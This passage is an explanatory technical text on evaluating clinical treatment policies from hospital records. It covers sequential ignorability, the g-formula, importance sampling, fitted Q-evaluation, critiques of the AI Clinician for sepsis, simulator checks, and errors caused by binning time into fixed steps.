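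Sequential ignorability is unconfoundedness at every decision. Among patients with the same recorded history Hₜ, the treatment Aₜ must be unrelated to how they would fare under each possible course of treatment from then on. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) write in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that this condition is "almost always violated" when researchers do not know how the decisions were made. Emergency patients may have no earlier records at the hospital. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can complicate sepsis and delay its diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics.

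Worlds A and B both satisfy consistency and overlap, but only World A satisfies ignorability. The choice between the two opposite verdicts therefore depends entirely on whether ignorability holds, which the records cannot confirm.

### The g-formula and time-varying confounding

When the three conditions hold, a formula that the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986 gives the policy's value. For two decisions, let l₁ be the patient's recorded condition before the first treatment and l₂ the condition before the second. The policy chooses a₁ on the basis of l₁, and a₂ on the basis of everything recorded by then. Robins's g-formula is

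V(π) = Σ P(l₁) P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) E[Y | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂],

where the sum runs over all values of l₁ and l₂.

The calculation moves forward in time, starting with the share of patients in each initial condition. For each condition, it uses the patients who received the recommended treatment a₁ to work out how patients' conditions would change. It then averages the outcomes of those who also received a₂ for each path, and weights each average by how common that path would be under the policy. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* shows that analysts can also work backwards from the last decision, taking one average inside another.

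Analysts use this step-by-step approach because of time-varying confounding. In sepsis care, a patient's blood pressure influences the next vasopressor dose and also predicts survival, so analysts must adjust for it as a confounder. But blood pressure is also partly a result of the previous dose. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why ordinary adjustment, which compares patients with the same value of the confounder, fails in this situation.

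Adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment removes part of the treatment's effect. If a first dose saves lives by raising blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure hides that benefit. The adjustment also creates misleading comparisons. A patient whose pressure is still low after a vasopressor is probably sicker than one whose pressure is equally low without it, so comparing the two makes the drug look worse than it is.

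*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people to show how large these errors can be. Each person may receive a treatment at two points, and some develop what can be thought of as a symptom in between. The symptom appears in 60 per cent of those who did not have the first treatment and 20 per cent of those who did, and it influences who gets the second. Because the cohort is invented, Shinozaki and Suzuki know what would have happened to everyone under every combination of treatments.

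| Method | Risk if never treated | Risk if always treated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the symptom | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary adjustment for the symptom | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| g-formula | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| True risk | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The treatment lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, but it seems harmful if the analyst ignores the symptom and useless after ordinary adjustment. Among people treated both times, the risk is 0.8 with the symptom and 0.4 without it. Ordinary adjustment weights these figures by how common the symptom is in the whole cohort, 48 per cent, and gives 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.4 = 0.59. But only 20 per cent would have the symptom if everyone received the first treatment, so the g-formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

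Choosing the right method therefore matters a lot, even with no hidden confounder. The g-formula is correct here because the cohort satisfies sequential ignorability, which Shinozaki and Suzuki can confirm from their table of potential outcomes. A hospital database has no such table, so the assumption cannot be confirmed there. *gfoRmula*, which describes a software package for these calculations, says that the result equals the outcome under a policy only if "untestable assumptions" hold. In the leaf, the formula gives 30 per cent mortality without the drug in both worlds, but the true figure in World B is 45 per cent.

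### What the records establish without ignorability

The records do rule out some answers. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate the range that remains without assuming anything about why people received their treatments.

If the hospital had withheld the drug from everyone in the leaf, the 150 deaths among the 500 untreated patients would still have occurred. Nobody knows how many of the 500 treated patients would have died without the drug, so total deaths could have been anywhere from 150 to 650, a mortality of 15 to 65 per cent. If everyone had received the drug, the 200 deaths among the treated patients would still have occurred, along with between 0 and 500 deaths among the others, for a mortality of 20 to 70 per cent. The mortality rates in both worlds fall within these ranges.

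In general, let D be 1 if a patient dies and 0 if not, and D(a) the same outcome under treatment a. Then

P(D = 1, A = a) ≤ P(D(a) = 1) ≤ P(D = 1, A = a) + P(A ≠ a).

The width of the range is P(A ≠ a), the share of patients who did not receive treatment a. More records make the estimates of its two ends more precise but do not bring the ends closer together.

The effect of the drug is mortality with it minus mortality without it, which could be anywhere from 20 − 65 = −45 to 70 − 15 = +55 percentage points. For a single choice between two treatments, this range always includes zero. The lower end is minus the share of patients who either took the drug and survived or went without it and died, and the upper end is the share of all other patients. Since shares can't be negative, zero must lie between the two ends, so the records can never rule out that each patient would have had the same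 outcome either way.

The same is true of a comparison with current care, which is what validation requires. Following the leaf would change treatment only for the 500 patients who received the drug. At best, the 200 who died would have survived, and at worst, the 300 who survived would have died, so mortality could fall by up to 20 percentage points or rise by up to 30. If a policy changed one decision for only 5 per cent of patients, the range would be 5 points wide but would still include zero.

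Alvarez and Ferrando extend Manski's approach to several decisions and apply it to an invented cohort of a million people with HIV. The outcome is the number of CD4 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood. The average would be between 140.1 and 156.4 if everyone received treatment at both visits, and between 93.7 and 109.8 if nobody ever did. These ranges do not overlap, so treating everyone at both visits is better than never treating anyone.

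This does not contradict the result for the leaf, because the analysis relies on further assumptions about hidden confounding to conclude that treatment helps. It allows a hidden confounder only at the first visit, and that confounder can affect the final cell count only through the treatment and the viral load recorded at the second visit. A lasting hidden difference between patients, such as frailty, would violate these assumptions.

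A hospital still has to choose a treatment when the ranges overlap. Alvarez and Ferrando suggest choosing the one with the best worst case. In the leaf, the worst case is 65 per cent mortality without the drug and 70 per cent with it, so this rule would withhold the drug. The rule is reasonable under uncertainty, but withholding the drug would be the wrong choice in World B.

### Where the impossibility ends

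A researcher can tell the two worlds apart if they know how patients came to receive their treatments, and the surest way to know is to randomise. If a coin toss decided who in the leaf received the drug, about 40 per cent of treated and 30 per cent of untreated patients would die in World A, compared with about 29 and 45 per cent in World B. A million ordinary records would not help a researcher choose between the two worlds, but with 100 randomised patients in each group, they would pick the wrong one only about once in 40 times.

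Randomisation replaces ignorability with the assumption that chance assigned the treatments. Researchers can check this assumption by auditing the procedure and comparing the groups' recorded characteristics. But this applies only to the decisions that were randomised. If doctors choose freely after a randomised first dose, researchers analysing the full policy must still assume ignorability for the later doses.

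An instrument is something in ordinary care that acts a little like a coin toss. It changes who receives a treatment, is unrelated to how ill patients are, and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Suppose the duty roster assigns each patient in the leaf to one of two doctors, regardless of the patient's condition. The first gives the drug to 60 per cent of patients and the second to 40 per cent. In World A, mortality would be 36 per cent under the first doctor and 34 per cent under the second. In World B, if the first doctor's treatment rate is 20 percentage points higher both for patients with the sign and for those without it, mortality would be 33.4 and 36.6 per cent respectively. We can therefore tell which world is real by comparing the two doctors' patients, but not by comparing treated with untreated patients.

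We can confirm from the records that the two doctors use the drug at different rates, but not that they are alike in every other way that matters. If the doctor who gives the drug more often also gives antibiotics sooner, the difference in deaths may be due to the antibiotics. Data can sometimes be used to disprove the assumptions behind an instrument, but not to prove them. An instrument is also most informative about patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw. Without a further assumption about how similar the other patients are to them, it may give only a range for the average effect across all patients.

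Another approach is to use proxies, recorded variables that partly reveal the hidden one. Doctors' worries often affect what appears in the chart. Shahin and colleagues cite evidence that, for most common laboratory tests, whether and when a doctor ordered the test helps predict survival, regardless of the result. A prompt order for a lactate test might therefore serve as a proxy for a patient's alarming appearance.

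One noisy measurement of a hidden variable, such as a doctor's grade of a patient's true severity, is not always enough to tell whether a treatment helps. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Liu and Ghassami, 2026) gives two models of this situation that produce identical records, including the noisy measurements. Treatment reduces the share of patients with a good outcome from 50 to 40 per cent in one model but raises it from about 43 to 47 per cent in the other.

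The recorded grade is correct 80 per cent of the time in the model where treatment does harm and 90 per cent of the time in the model where it helps. Measuring the grade's accuracy in a separate study could therefore distinguish the two models. Liu and Ghassami prove that knowing how the proxy relates to the hidden variable is enough to identify the effect if several other conditions hold. The proxy's errors must be unrelated to the treatment and to how patients would fare, and the hidden variable must account for all remaining confounding. Shahin and colleagues note that two proxies can also be enough if they satisfy certain mathematical conditions. Researchers can test a proxy's accuracy if they can measure the hidden variable in some patients, but they cannot establish from the records alone that no other confounder exists.

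The last remedy is to record everything the decision-maker used. If software chose the treatments from logged inputs alone, there can be no hidden confounder. Engineers can test this by running the software again on the log and checking that it makes the same choices. But Namkoong and colleagues observe that even automated systems at technology companies often rely on information that nobody logs. Also, if the software always makes the same choice in the same state, it may never give the drug to patients in the leaf. There is then no overlap, and the log contains no evidence about what the drug would do for them. Software that chooses partly at random, and logs the probability of each choice, avoids both problems.

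Nobody can rerun a doctor's decision in this way. If nurses in World B started recording the sign, analysts would have the full table and could calculate that the drug saves lives, but they would still have to assume that the doctors had not noticed anything else.

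## Estimates of policy value from hospital records

Researchers can estimate a policy's value without using it on anyone if they accept the assumptions that make that value identifiable. In off-policy evaluation, they use records of what doctors did to estimate what the average outcome would have been if the policy had chosen the treatments.

Estimates of a policy's value from hospital records can be wrong because of sampling error or confounding. Sampling error shrinks as the number of patients grows, but bias from confounding does not. Confidence intervals and p-values account only for sampling error, so a precise estimate can still be badly wrong.

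### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. The weight for patient i is a product over all of that patient's decisions,

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the treatment given at decision t, hₜ is everything recorded by then and π_b is the behaviour policy. The estimated value is the average of wᵢYᵢ over all patients, where Yᵢ is the outcome. If the policy is twice as likely as doctors to choose the treatments a patient received, that patient counts double and stands in for a similar patient who received something else.

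A decision tree gives each treatment a probability π of either 1 or 0, so a single disagreement between the tree and the doctor sets the patient's weight to zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate. If the doctor's choices match the tree's throughout, the patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability that doctors would have made all those choices.

In the leaf from the previous section, 500 of 1,000 patients did not receive the drug, and 150 of them died. The policy is to withhold the drug in this leaf, so each untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient has a weight of 0. The estimated mortality is 2 × 150 / 1,000, or 30 per cent. This is correct in World A, but the true figure in World B is 45 per cent.

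The mistake in World B is in the denominator of the weights. Doctors there withheld the drug from 20 per cent of patients with the uncharted sign and 80 per cent of those without it. An analyst who knew which patients had the sign would use weights of 5 and 1.25 and get (5 × 70 + 1.25 × 80) / 1,000 = 45 per cent. Importance sampling needs the probability of each treatment given everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, but analysts can estimate that probability only from the charts.

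In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022), the learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients who were close to death. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors only about 40 per cent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Families' decisions to stop extraordinary measures are a real factor of this kind, and the training data did not include them. Ren and Liao suspected the same kind of gap behind toxic mimicry. Here, the gap could make a policy that keeps giving the drug look better than it is, because patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment look like patients who died for lack of a vasopressor.

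### How few patients match

Suppose doctors' choices match a decision tree's recommendations half the time, and a match at one decision does not affect the chance of a match at the next. With a decision every four hours for two days, the share of patients whose treatment matches the tree at all 12 decisions would be (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. With a 90 per cent match rate at each decision, that share would be 28 per cent.

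With so few matches, the simple average can give absurd results. If one patient among 3,855 matches, has a weight of 4,096 and dies, the estimated mortality is 106 per cent. Analysts therefore often use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Normalizing the weights to sum to one keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes and makes it less variable, but introduces some bias in small samples. If one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is still little more than that patient's outcome.

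The effective sample size measures this problem. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. The usual formula is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of patient i. If ten patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, it is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2.

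Gottesman and colleagues report that a sepsis policy they evaluated on 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. If it were 36 and the estimated mortality were 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 33 per cent. The data would then be compatible with a policy that lowers mortality from 20 to 10 per cent or raises it to 30. They conclude that these methods are most reliable for refining what doctors already do, since a policy close to current practice matches the treatment that more patients received.

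They treat confounding separately, asking whether the data include everything that influenced the doctors. A large effective sample size does not address confounding. The leaf has an effective sample size of 500, which gives a 95 per cent interval for mortality of 26 to 34 per cent, but the true mortality in World B is 45 per cent.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another method avoids multiplying weights by using regression. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward for a patient in state s who receives treatment a now and follows the policy afterwards. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, give an algorithm for a more elaborate version. The basic procedure is:

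1. Start with a guess for Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, calculate a target: the reward at that step plus the current Q for the patient's next state and the treatment the policy would choose there. At the final step, the target is just the reward.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the target from the patient's state and the treatment actually given. The result is the new Q.
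4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q stops changing.
5. Average Q over patients' initial states, using the treatment that the policy would choose in each.

Analysts often multiply future rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. If the only reward is survival at the end, the first round of regression estimates how the last treatment relates to survival, and each later round extends the estimate one decision further back. This is much like working backwards through the g-formula.

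The method can learn from patients who match the policy for only part of their stay, so it usually gives steadier estimates than importance sampling. But when few patients in a state received the policy's treatment, the regression has to extrapolate from dissimilar patients. The regression may also be too simple to capture the true values. The confidence interval can be narrow despite either problem. Like the g-formula, the method would estimate 30 per cent mortality for the leaf in both worlds.

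Some analysts skip this procedure and take the value from the same Q-network that produced the policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two approaches over about 450 training runs and found that the shortcut gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large. This is probably because the policy picks whichever treatment the network rates highest, so it tends to pick treatments the network overrates.

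Doubly robust methods combine regression with weighting. With enough data, they give the right answer if either the regression or the weights are correct, but a hidden confounder can make both wrong.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The 2018 AI Clinician paper used weighted importance sampling to argue that its system would keep more sepsis patients alive than doctors did. It grouped patients' measurements in MIMIC-III into 750 states and counted how often each of 25 treatments was followed by a move from one state to another. From these counts it calculated the policy with the best expected survival, leaving out treatments that doctors had rarely given. It did this 500 times with different groupings, scored the resulting policies on held-out patients, and kept the one whose score had the highest lower confidence limit.

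They then tested this policy, the AI Clinician, on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

Since strict matching would have removed most patients, the developers scored a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99 per cent of the time and chooses another treatment 1 per cent of the time. Every patient then keeps some weight. But if that 1 per cent is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, the policy's probability used in the weight becomes about 2,400 times smaller each time a patient's treatment differs from the recommendation. The estimate therefore still depends mostly on the few patients whose treatment matched the recommendations.

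Testing on a second database was a strength, because the best of 500 policies may have scored well partly by luck. It protects much less against confounding, which can recur in other hospitals. Confounding may also explain the results of the dose comparison, if patients who received much more than the recommended dose were sicker to begin with.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point to the developers' published results, in which a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test". They note that about two thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, and that these patients were healthier. If 750 states are too coarse to separate them fully from sicker patients, the no-treatment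 policy will look safer than it is because of confounding, not sampling error.

They also tried to reproduce the method on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy scored about 40, which corresponds to roughly 30 per cent mortality, while 40 per cent of these patients had died. Yet when they plotted its recommendations for one patient, it advised no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg. Doctors could see this problem in the plot but not in the score. This was only one patient, and the reproduction used sicker patients and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, so it does not prove that the original system had the same fault.

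Jeter and colleagues also argue that, under importance sampling, a policy can score well by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients. When such a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. But the case gets almost no weight in the estimate for a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

Patients who did not receive the policy's treatment drop out of the estimate. In principle, the weights correct for this by counting similar patients who did receive it more heavily. The correction fails if there are too few of those similar patients (sampling error) or if they were less sick in ways the state does not capture (confounding). Both problems are likely for severely ill patients.

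Long time steps can also make the data misleading. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure may collapse, a doctor may start a vasopressor, and the pressure may recover. The averaged record can then show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving a vasopressor, and a system could learn that this is good treatment.

### When random doses beat doctors

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) expanded the check with a no-drug policy into a large experiment. It used data on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III to compare ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients and under three definitions of reward. With repeated runs, there were 17,550 evaluations. Some policies came from reinforcement learning, which searches for the treatments with the highest long-term reward. One imitated clinicians, and others were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random.

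The table gives some of the results for a reward based on an early-warning score, which measures how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. The reward subtracts the patient's risk at every step and another point for death, so values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' figure is the average reward in the records.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
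| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Clinicians (recorded average) | −4.39 | −4.39 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the clinicians and two of the three learned policies shown. The doubly robust estimates put every policy far ahead of the clinicians, and by those estimates the second-best policy was to give every patient the maximum doses of fluids and vasopressors. No doctor would believe that this is nearly the best possible care, so the estimates must be wrong. The best method also changed with the reward. Deep Q-networks won most often with the early-warning score and conservative Q-learning with survival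 alone, while imitation beat all the learned policies with an organ-failure score.

Luo and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the estimated behaviour policy, the model of how doctors chose treatments. A patient gets a very large weight when doctors were unlikely to choose the treatments that patient received, so the smallest probabilities matter most, and the model tended to get those most wrong. If the true probability of a treatment is 2 per cent and the model estimates 1 per cent, the weight doubles, and such errors multiply over a series of decisions. Luo and colleagues tried calibrating the model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often doctors made each choice, but this made the largest weights even larger.

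These are errors of estimation, which better models and more data might reduce. The experiment cannot show how much confounding was also present. Comparing a policy with random doses can therefore expose a bad evaluation method, but a method that passes may still give confounded estimates, because random doses would probably score worse than doctors in many confounded datasets too.

### A gain that shrank when prognosis was removed

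Rhee studied 44,894 stroke patients in a South Korean registry. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly to prevent blood clots, at two points: early treatment and discharge. Doctors rarely used some of the treatments, and even with only two decisions, the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent, equivalent to about 94 patients in the full group. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

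The reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, with a penalty if the patient got worse in the first days. By this measure, the learned policy improved on doctors' choices by an estimated 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This is a tiny gain, about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The p-value reflects only how much the estimate varied over 15 fits to overlapping parts of the same registry, so it does not establish that the gain is real.

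Rhee suspected that the reward reflected how ill patients were on arrival as well as how much treatment helped them. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. A patient who did better than expected now earned a positive reward, even if left with a serious disability. After Rhee made the same correction to the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). In a separate analysis of disability after one year, the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

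In theory, this subtraction should lower both policies' values equally and leave the gap between them unchanged, because a patient's prognosis on arrival is the same under either policy. The most likely reason the gap changed is that the regression had not fully separated the effect of severity from that of treatment. Rhee also retrained the policy for each version of the reward, so the two figures are not for exactly the same policy.

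Unlike the sign in World B, this severity was in the records, so a better regression could in principle remove the error. Rhee describes the subtraction as a stress test, not as a way to measure the true effect of treatment.

The corrected result does not rule out a benefit from the policy. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.002 to +0.007. Rhee estimates that the correction might remove up to 27 per cent of a real benefit, but the gain would still be very small after allowing for that. Current care may also have left little room for improvement, since more than 80 per cent of patients with an irregular heartbeat that raises stroke risk already received the recommended type of drug.

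### When the recorded treatment is wrong

All these methods assume that the chart shows what the patient received. But nurses may record a drug late, or a doctor may order one that nobody gives. The recorded treatment then differs from the one that led to the outcome, which violates consistency even if there is no confounding.

Bian and colleagues developed a method that treats the true treatment as hidden and the recorded one as evidence of it. The method starts with a guess at the probability that each patient actually received the treatment at each step. It uses these probabilities to fit models of doctors' choices, recording errors, outcomes and changes in the patient's condition, then uses the models to improve the probabilities. It repeats this until the results stabilize, and combines weights with a form of fitted Q-evaluation to estimate the policy's value.

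They applied it to 500 MIMIC-III stays with 20 decisions each and compared three rules that anyone could follow: always give intravenous fluid, never give it, or give it when the SOFA score is at least 3. SOFA measures organ failure, and higher scores are worse. The values in the table are discounted sums of SOFA scores over time. Dividing them by 10 gives a weighted average score, so 62.10 corresponds to about 6.2.

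| Rule | Recorded treatment assumed correct (95% interval) | Recording errors allowed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.91 (64.27 to 69.55) | 65.92 (64.30 to 67.53) |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |

Allowing for recording errors keeps the rules in the same order but widens the gap between always and never giving fluid from 0.86 to 6.53. Under the standard analysis, the intervals overlap so much that the data hardly distinguish the rules, and a reader would probably conclude that the choice hardly matters. Once the method allows for recording errors, the interval for always giving fluid no longer overlaps with the other two, so a reader would probably conclude that patients should always get fluid.

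Allowing for errors in the records makes the intervals narrower, at least partly because the method adds assumptions. It uses the patient's outcome and next condition to help infer which treatment was really given, and assumes that the recorded treatment, the outcome and the next condition are independent of one another given the true treatment and current state. Severity missing from the chart could easily violate this assumption by affecting both the outcome and the next condition. The method might then wrongly treat the effects of severity as evidence about who received fluid.

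The study also included only stays with complete data for all 20 decisions, which may have excluded patients who died or recovered quickly. Bian and colleagues present the study to illustrate how much recording errors could matter, and it would be a weak basis for giving every patient fluid at every step. The randomised trials of fluid strategies covered in a later section are a much better guide.

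### Policies designed to be evaluated

The effective sample shrinks as a policy moves away from current practice, so researchers can choose policies that stay close to current practice. Matsson and colleagues fit a decision tree to doctors' choices, so that each leaf groups patients whom doctors tend to treat alike. One of their policies always recommends the most common treatment in a patient's leaf. Others choose among the two or three most common treatments in the same proportions as doctors do. All of these policies therefore recommend only treatments that doctors often gave to similar patients.

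They built these policies from part of their MIMIC-III sepsis data and used weighted importance sampling to score them on the rest, about 2,297 patients. They repeated this for 50 random splits of the data. The values are on the same scale as the AI Clinician's.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current care | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
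| Two most common treatments | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest score, implying that almost 99 per cent of patients would survive. But its effective sample size is only 1.6, because the estimate gives huge weights to patients who received a series of unusual treatments. One or two patients can therefore determine the result, and since about 86 per cent of patients survived, those one or two usually did too. The deep Q-network's score has the same weakness. A researcher who picked the policy with the highest score would be relying on one of the least reliable estimates in the table.

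The estimates for the common-treatment policies are much more precise. With survival near 87 per cent, an effective sample of 64 gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, and one of 629 reduces it to about 2.6. But the estimated improvements over current care are only 1.25 and 1.75 points, so even the more precise estimate does not clearly establish a benefit. The estimate for the policy with three treatments is more precise because that policy changes current care less, and if it allowed all 25 treatments, it would reproduce current care.

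Policy values are easier to estimate precisely when treatment changes slowly. Matsson and colleagues also studied rheumatoid arthritis, in which patients see a doctor every few months and often stay on the same drug. The most-common-treatment policy had an effective sample size of 406 in that study, compared with 779 for current care, and its estimated benefit was clearly larger than the sampling error. Whether that benefit is real still depends on why doctors gave some patients the usual drug and others something else.

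Matsson and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded state includes every confounder, which is the sequential ignorability condition from the previous section. Choosing common treatments cannot guarantee that this assumption holds. In World B, doctors gave and withheld the drug equally often, so the records had the best possible overlap, but the estimate was still wrong by 15 percentage points. Matsson and colleagues warn that the risk is greatest for the policy that picks the treatment with the best recorded outcome, because its estimated value may be too high if a hidden confounder remains within the leaves. In World B, that policy would withhold the drug.

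The readable tree helps somewhat with confounding because it describes how doctors appear to make their decisions. A doctor who reads it may notice that it leaves out the colour of a patient's skin, which she always checks before starting a vasopressor. Analysts would then know to start recording it, and that it may confound the data they already have.

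## Simulated patients, where the true effect is known

With simulated patients, unlike real ones, researchers can check an estimate made from old records against the results of using the policy. A simulator is a program that takes a patient's condition and a treatment and generates the patient's next condition. Researchers let a stand-in for the doctor treat simulated patients, then estimate a new policy's value from those records alone. Next, they run the new policy in the simulator and compare the results with the estimate. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluation has failed, and the researchers can change one part of the setup at a time to find out why.

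Few studies include this check. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that learned treatment policies from health records. Three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

### A policy that stopped treatment too soon

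*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a simple simulator of sepsis. Each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Patients die if at least three signs are abnormal at once, and go home once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

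The simulated doctor knew everything about each patient, including whether they had diabetes, and followed the best possible policy but chose at random 5 per cent of the time. Oberst and Sontag generated records of 1,000 patients treated this way, then hid glucose and diabetes from the learner. Like the AI Clinician's developers, they counted moves between states in the remaining data and calculated the policy that looked best under those counts.

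Discharge counted as +1, death as −1 and neither as 0. The new policy scored higher than the doctor's under both weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate, which ran the policy inside the model built from the counts. But in the original simulator, the new policy did worse than the doctor's.

Suppose 100 patients have normal heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, but 20 of them have dangerously low glucose. The doctor stops treatment for the other 80, who go home, and keeps treating the 20. If the records omit glucose, it seems that any patient with these normal readings can go home as soon as treatment stops. A policy that stops treatment for all 100 would then look perfect, even though 20 of them would still be ill.

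Oberst and Sontag confirmed that the new policy chose only treatments that the doctor had used in the same recorded state, so gaps in overlap do not explain the failure.

To find the fault, Oberst and Sontag used the model to predict what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. In about 10 per cent of cases, the patient had died but the model predicted discharge. They examined one of these patients in detail and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A doctor reviewing the full chart could notice this if glucose had been measured but left out of the analysis. These individual predictions need an extra assumption about how chance would have affected the same patient under another treatment. They show that different assumptions can fit the same data and give different answers.

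*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the experiment with no hidden variables. In that version, weighted importance sampling on held-out patients came closer to the truth, but the model-based estimate was still too high. The paper attributes the remaining error to extrapolation from limited data. These results suggest that hidden variables caused much of the error in importance sampling, but that the model-based estimate would have been too high even without them.

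Oberst and Sontag set up the experiment so that the new policy would probably do badly. The doctor was almost perfect, and the learner had few patients and incomplete data. The result proves that standard estimates can favour a worse policy without any warning, but we can't infer from it how often this happens with real records.

### When fixed time steps rearrange events

Many sepsis studies divide time into four-hour steps. Doctors do not work to these steps, so analysts combine whatever happened within each one, a practice called binning. In Frost and colleagues' review, 43 of the 50 studies used data resampled into regular intervals.

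Binning data into time steps can give a policy information from the future. Suppose a step runs from 8 am to noon, a doctor raises the vasopressor dose at 9, and a lactate result arrives at 11. If the analyst assigns both to the same step, the 11 am result becomes part of the state on which the doctor appears to have based the 9 am dose. A policy trained on these data learns to choose doses using results that the doses may already have changed, and that would not exist yet when a doctor had to choose the dose at the bedside.

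*Off by a Beat* (Tang et al., 2026) reports this kind of time-indexing error in much of the sepsis literature. Testing on held-out patients does not reveal the error if analysts prepare those patients' records the same way, because the policy again receives results from after the decision.

According to Frost and colleagues, the recommended remedy is to pair the treatment in each step with measurements from the step before. This keeps future results out of the state, but it can leave out the measurement that prompted the treatment. If a patient's glucose is high at 8:30 and a nurse raises the insulin at 8:44, the data show the nurse responding to glucose levels from before 8:00. The high reading then appears to be a result of the extra insulin.

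Frost and colleagues measured how common this is in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin. They identified 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped it after a low one, typically 8 minutes later. Binning reversed the apparent order in more than 70 per cent of these pairs, and wider bins reversed more. This is expected, because if bins start at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour bin about 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour bin about 94 per cent.

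Averaging within each step also hid many episodes of abnormally high or low glucose, much as it can hide a brief collapse in blood pressure.

Binning can therefore turn a measurement that staff recorded into a hidden confounder. The high glucose reading influenced both the insulin dose and the patient's later glucose, but it is missing from the state the analyst uses to explain the dose.

Frost and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin-dosing systems. They used 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A moderately good dosing program stood in for the clinician and made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

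The researchers trained three kinds of policy on the original records, on versions binned into two-hour and four-hour steps, and on an interpolated version in which every 10 minutes counted as a new decision. One kind was trained to imitate the simulated clinician, and the other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, were trained to improve on it. The researchers repeated each training run 50 times and then used the policies to treat the test patients.

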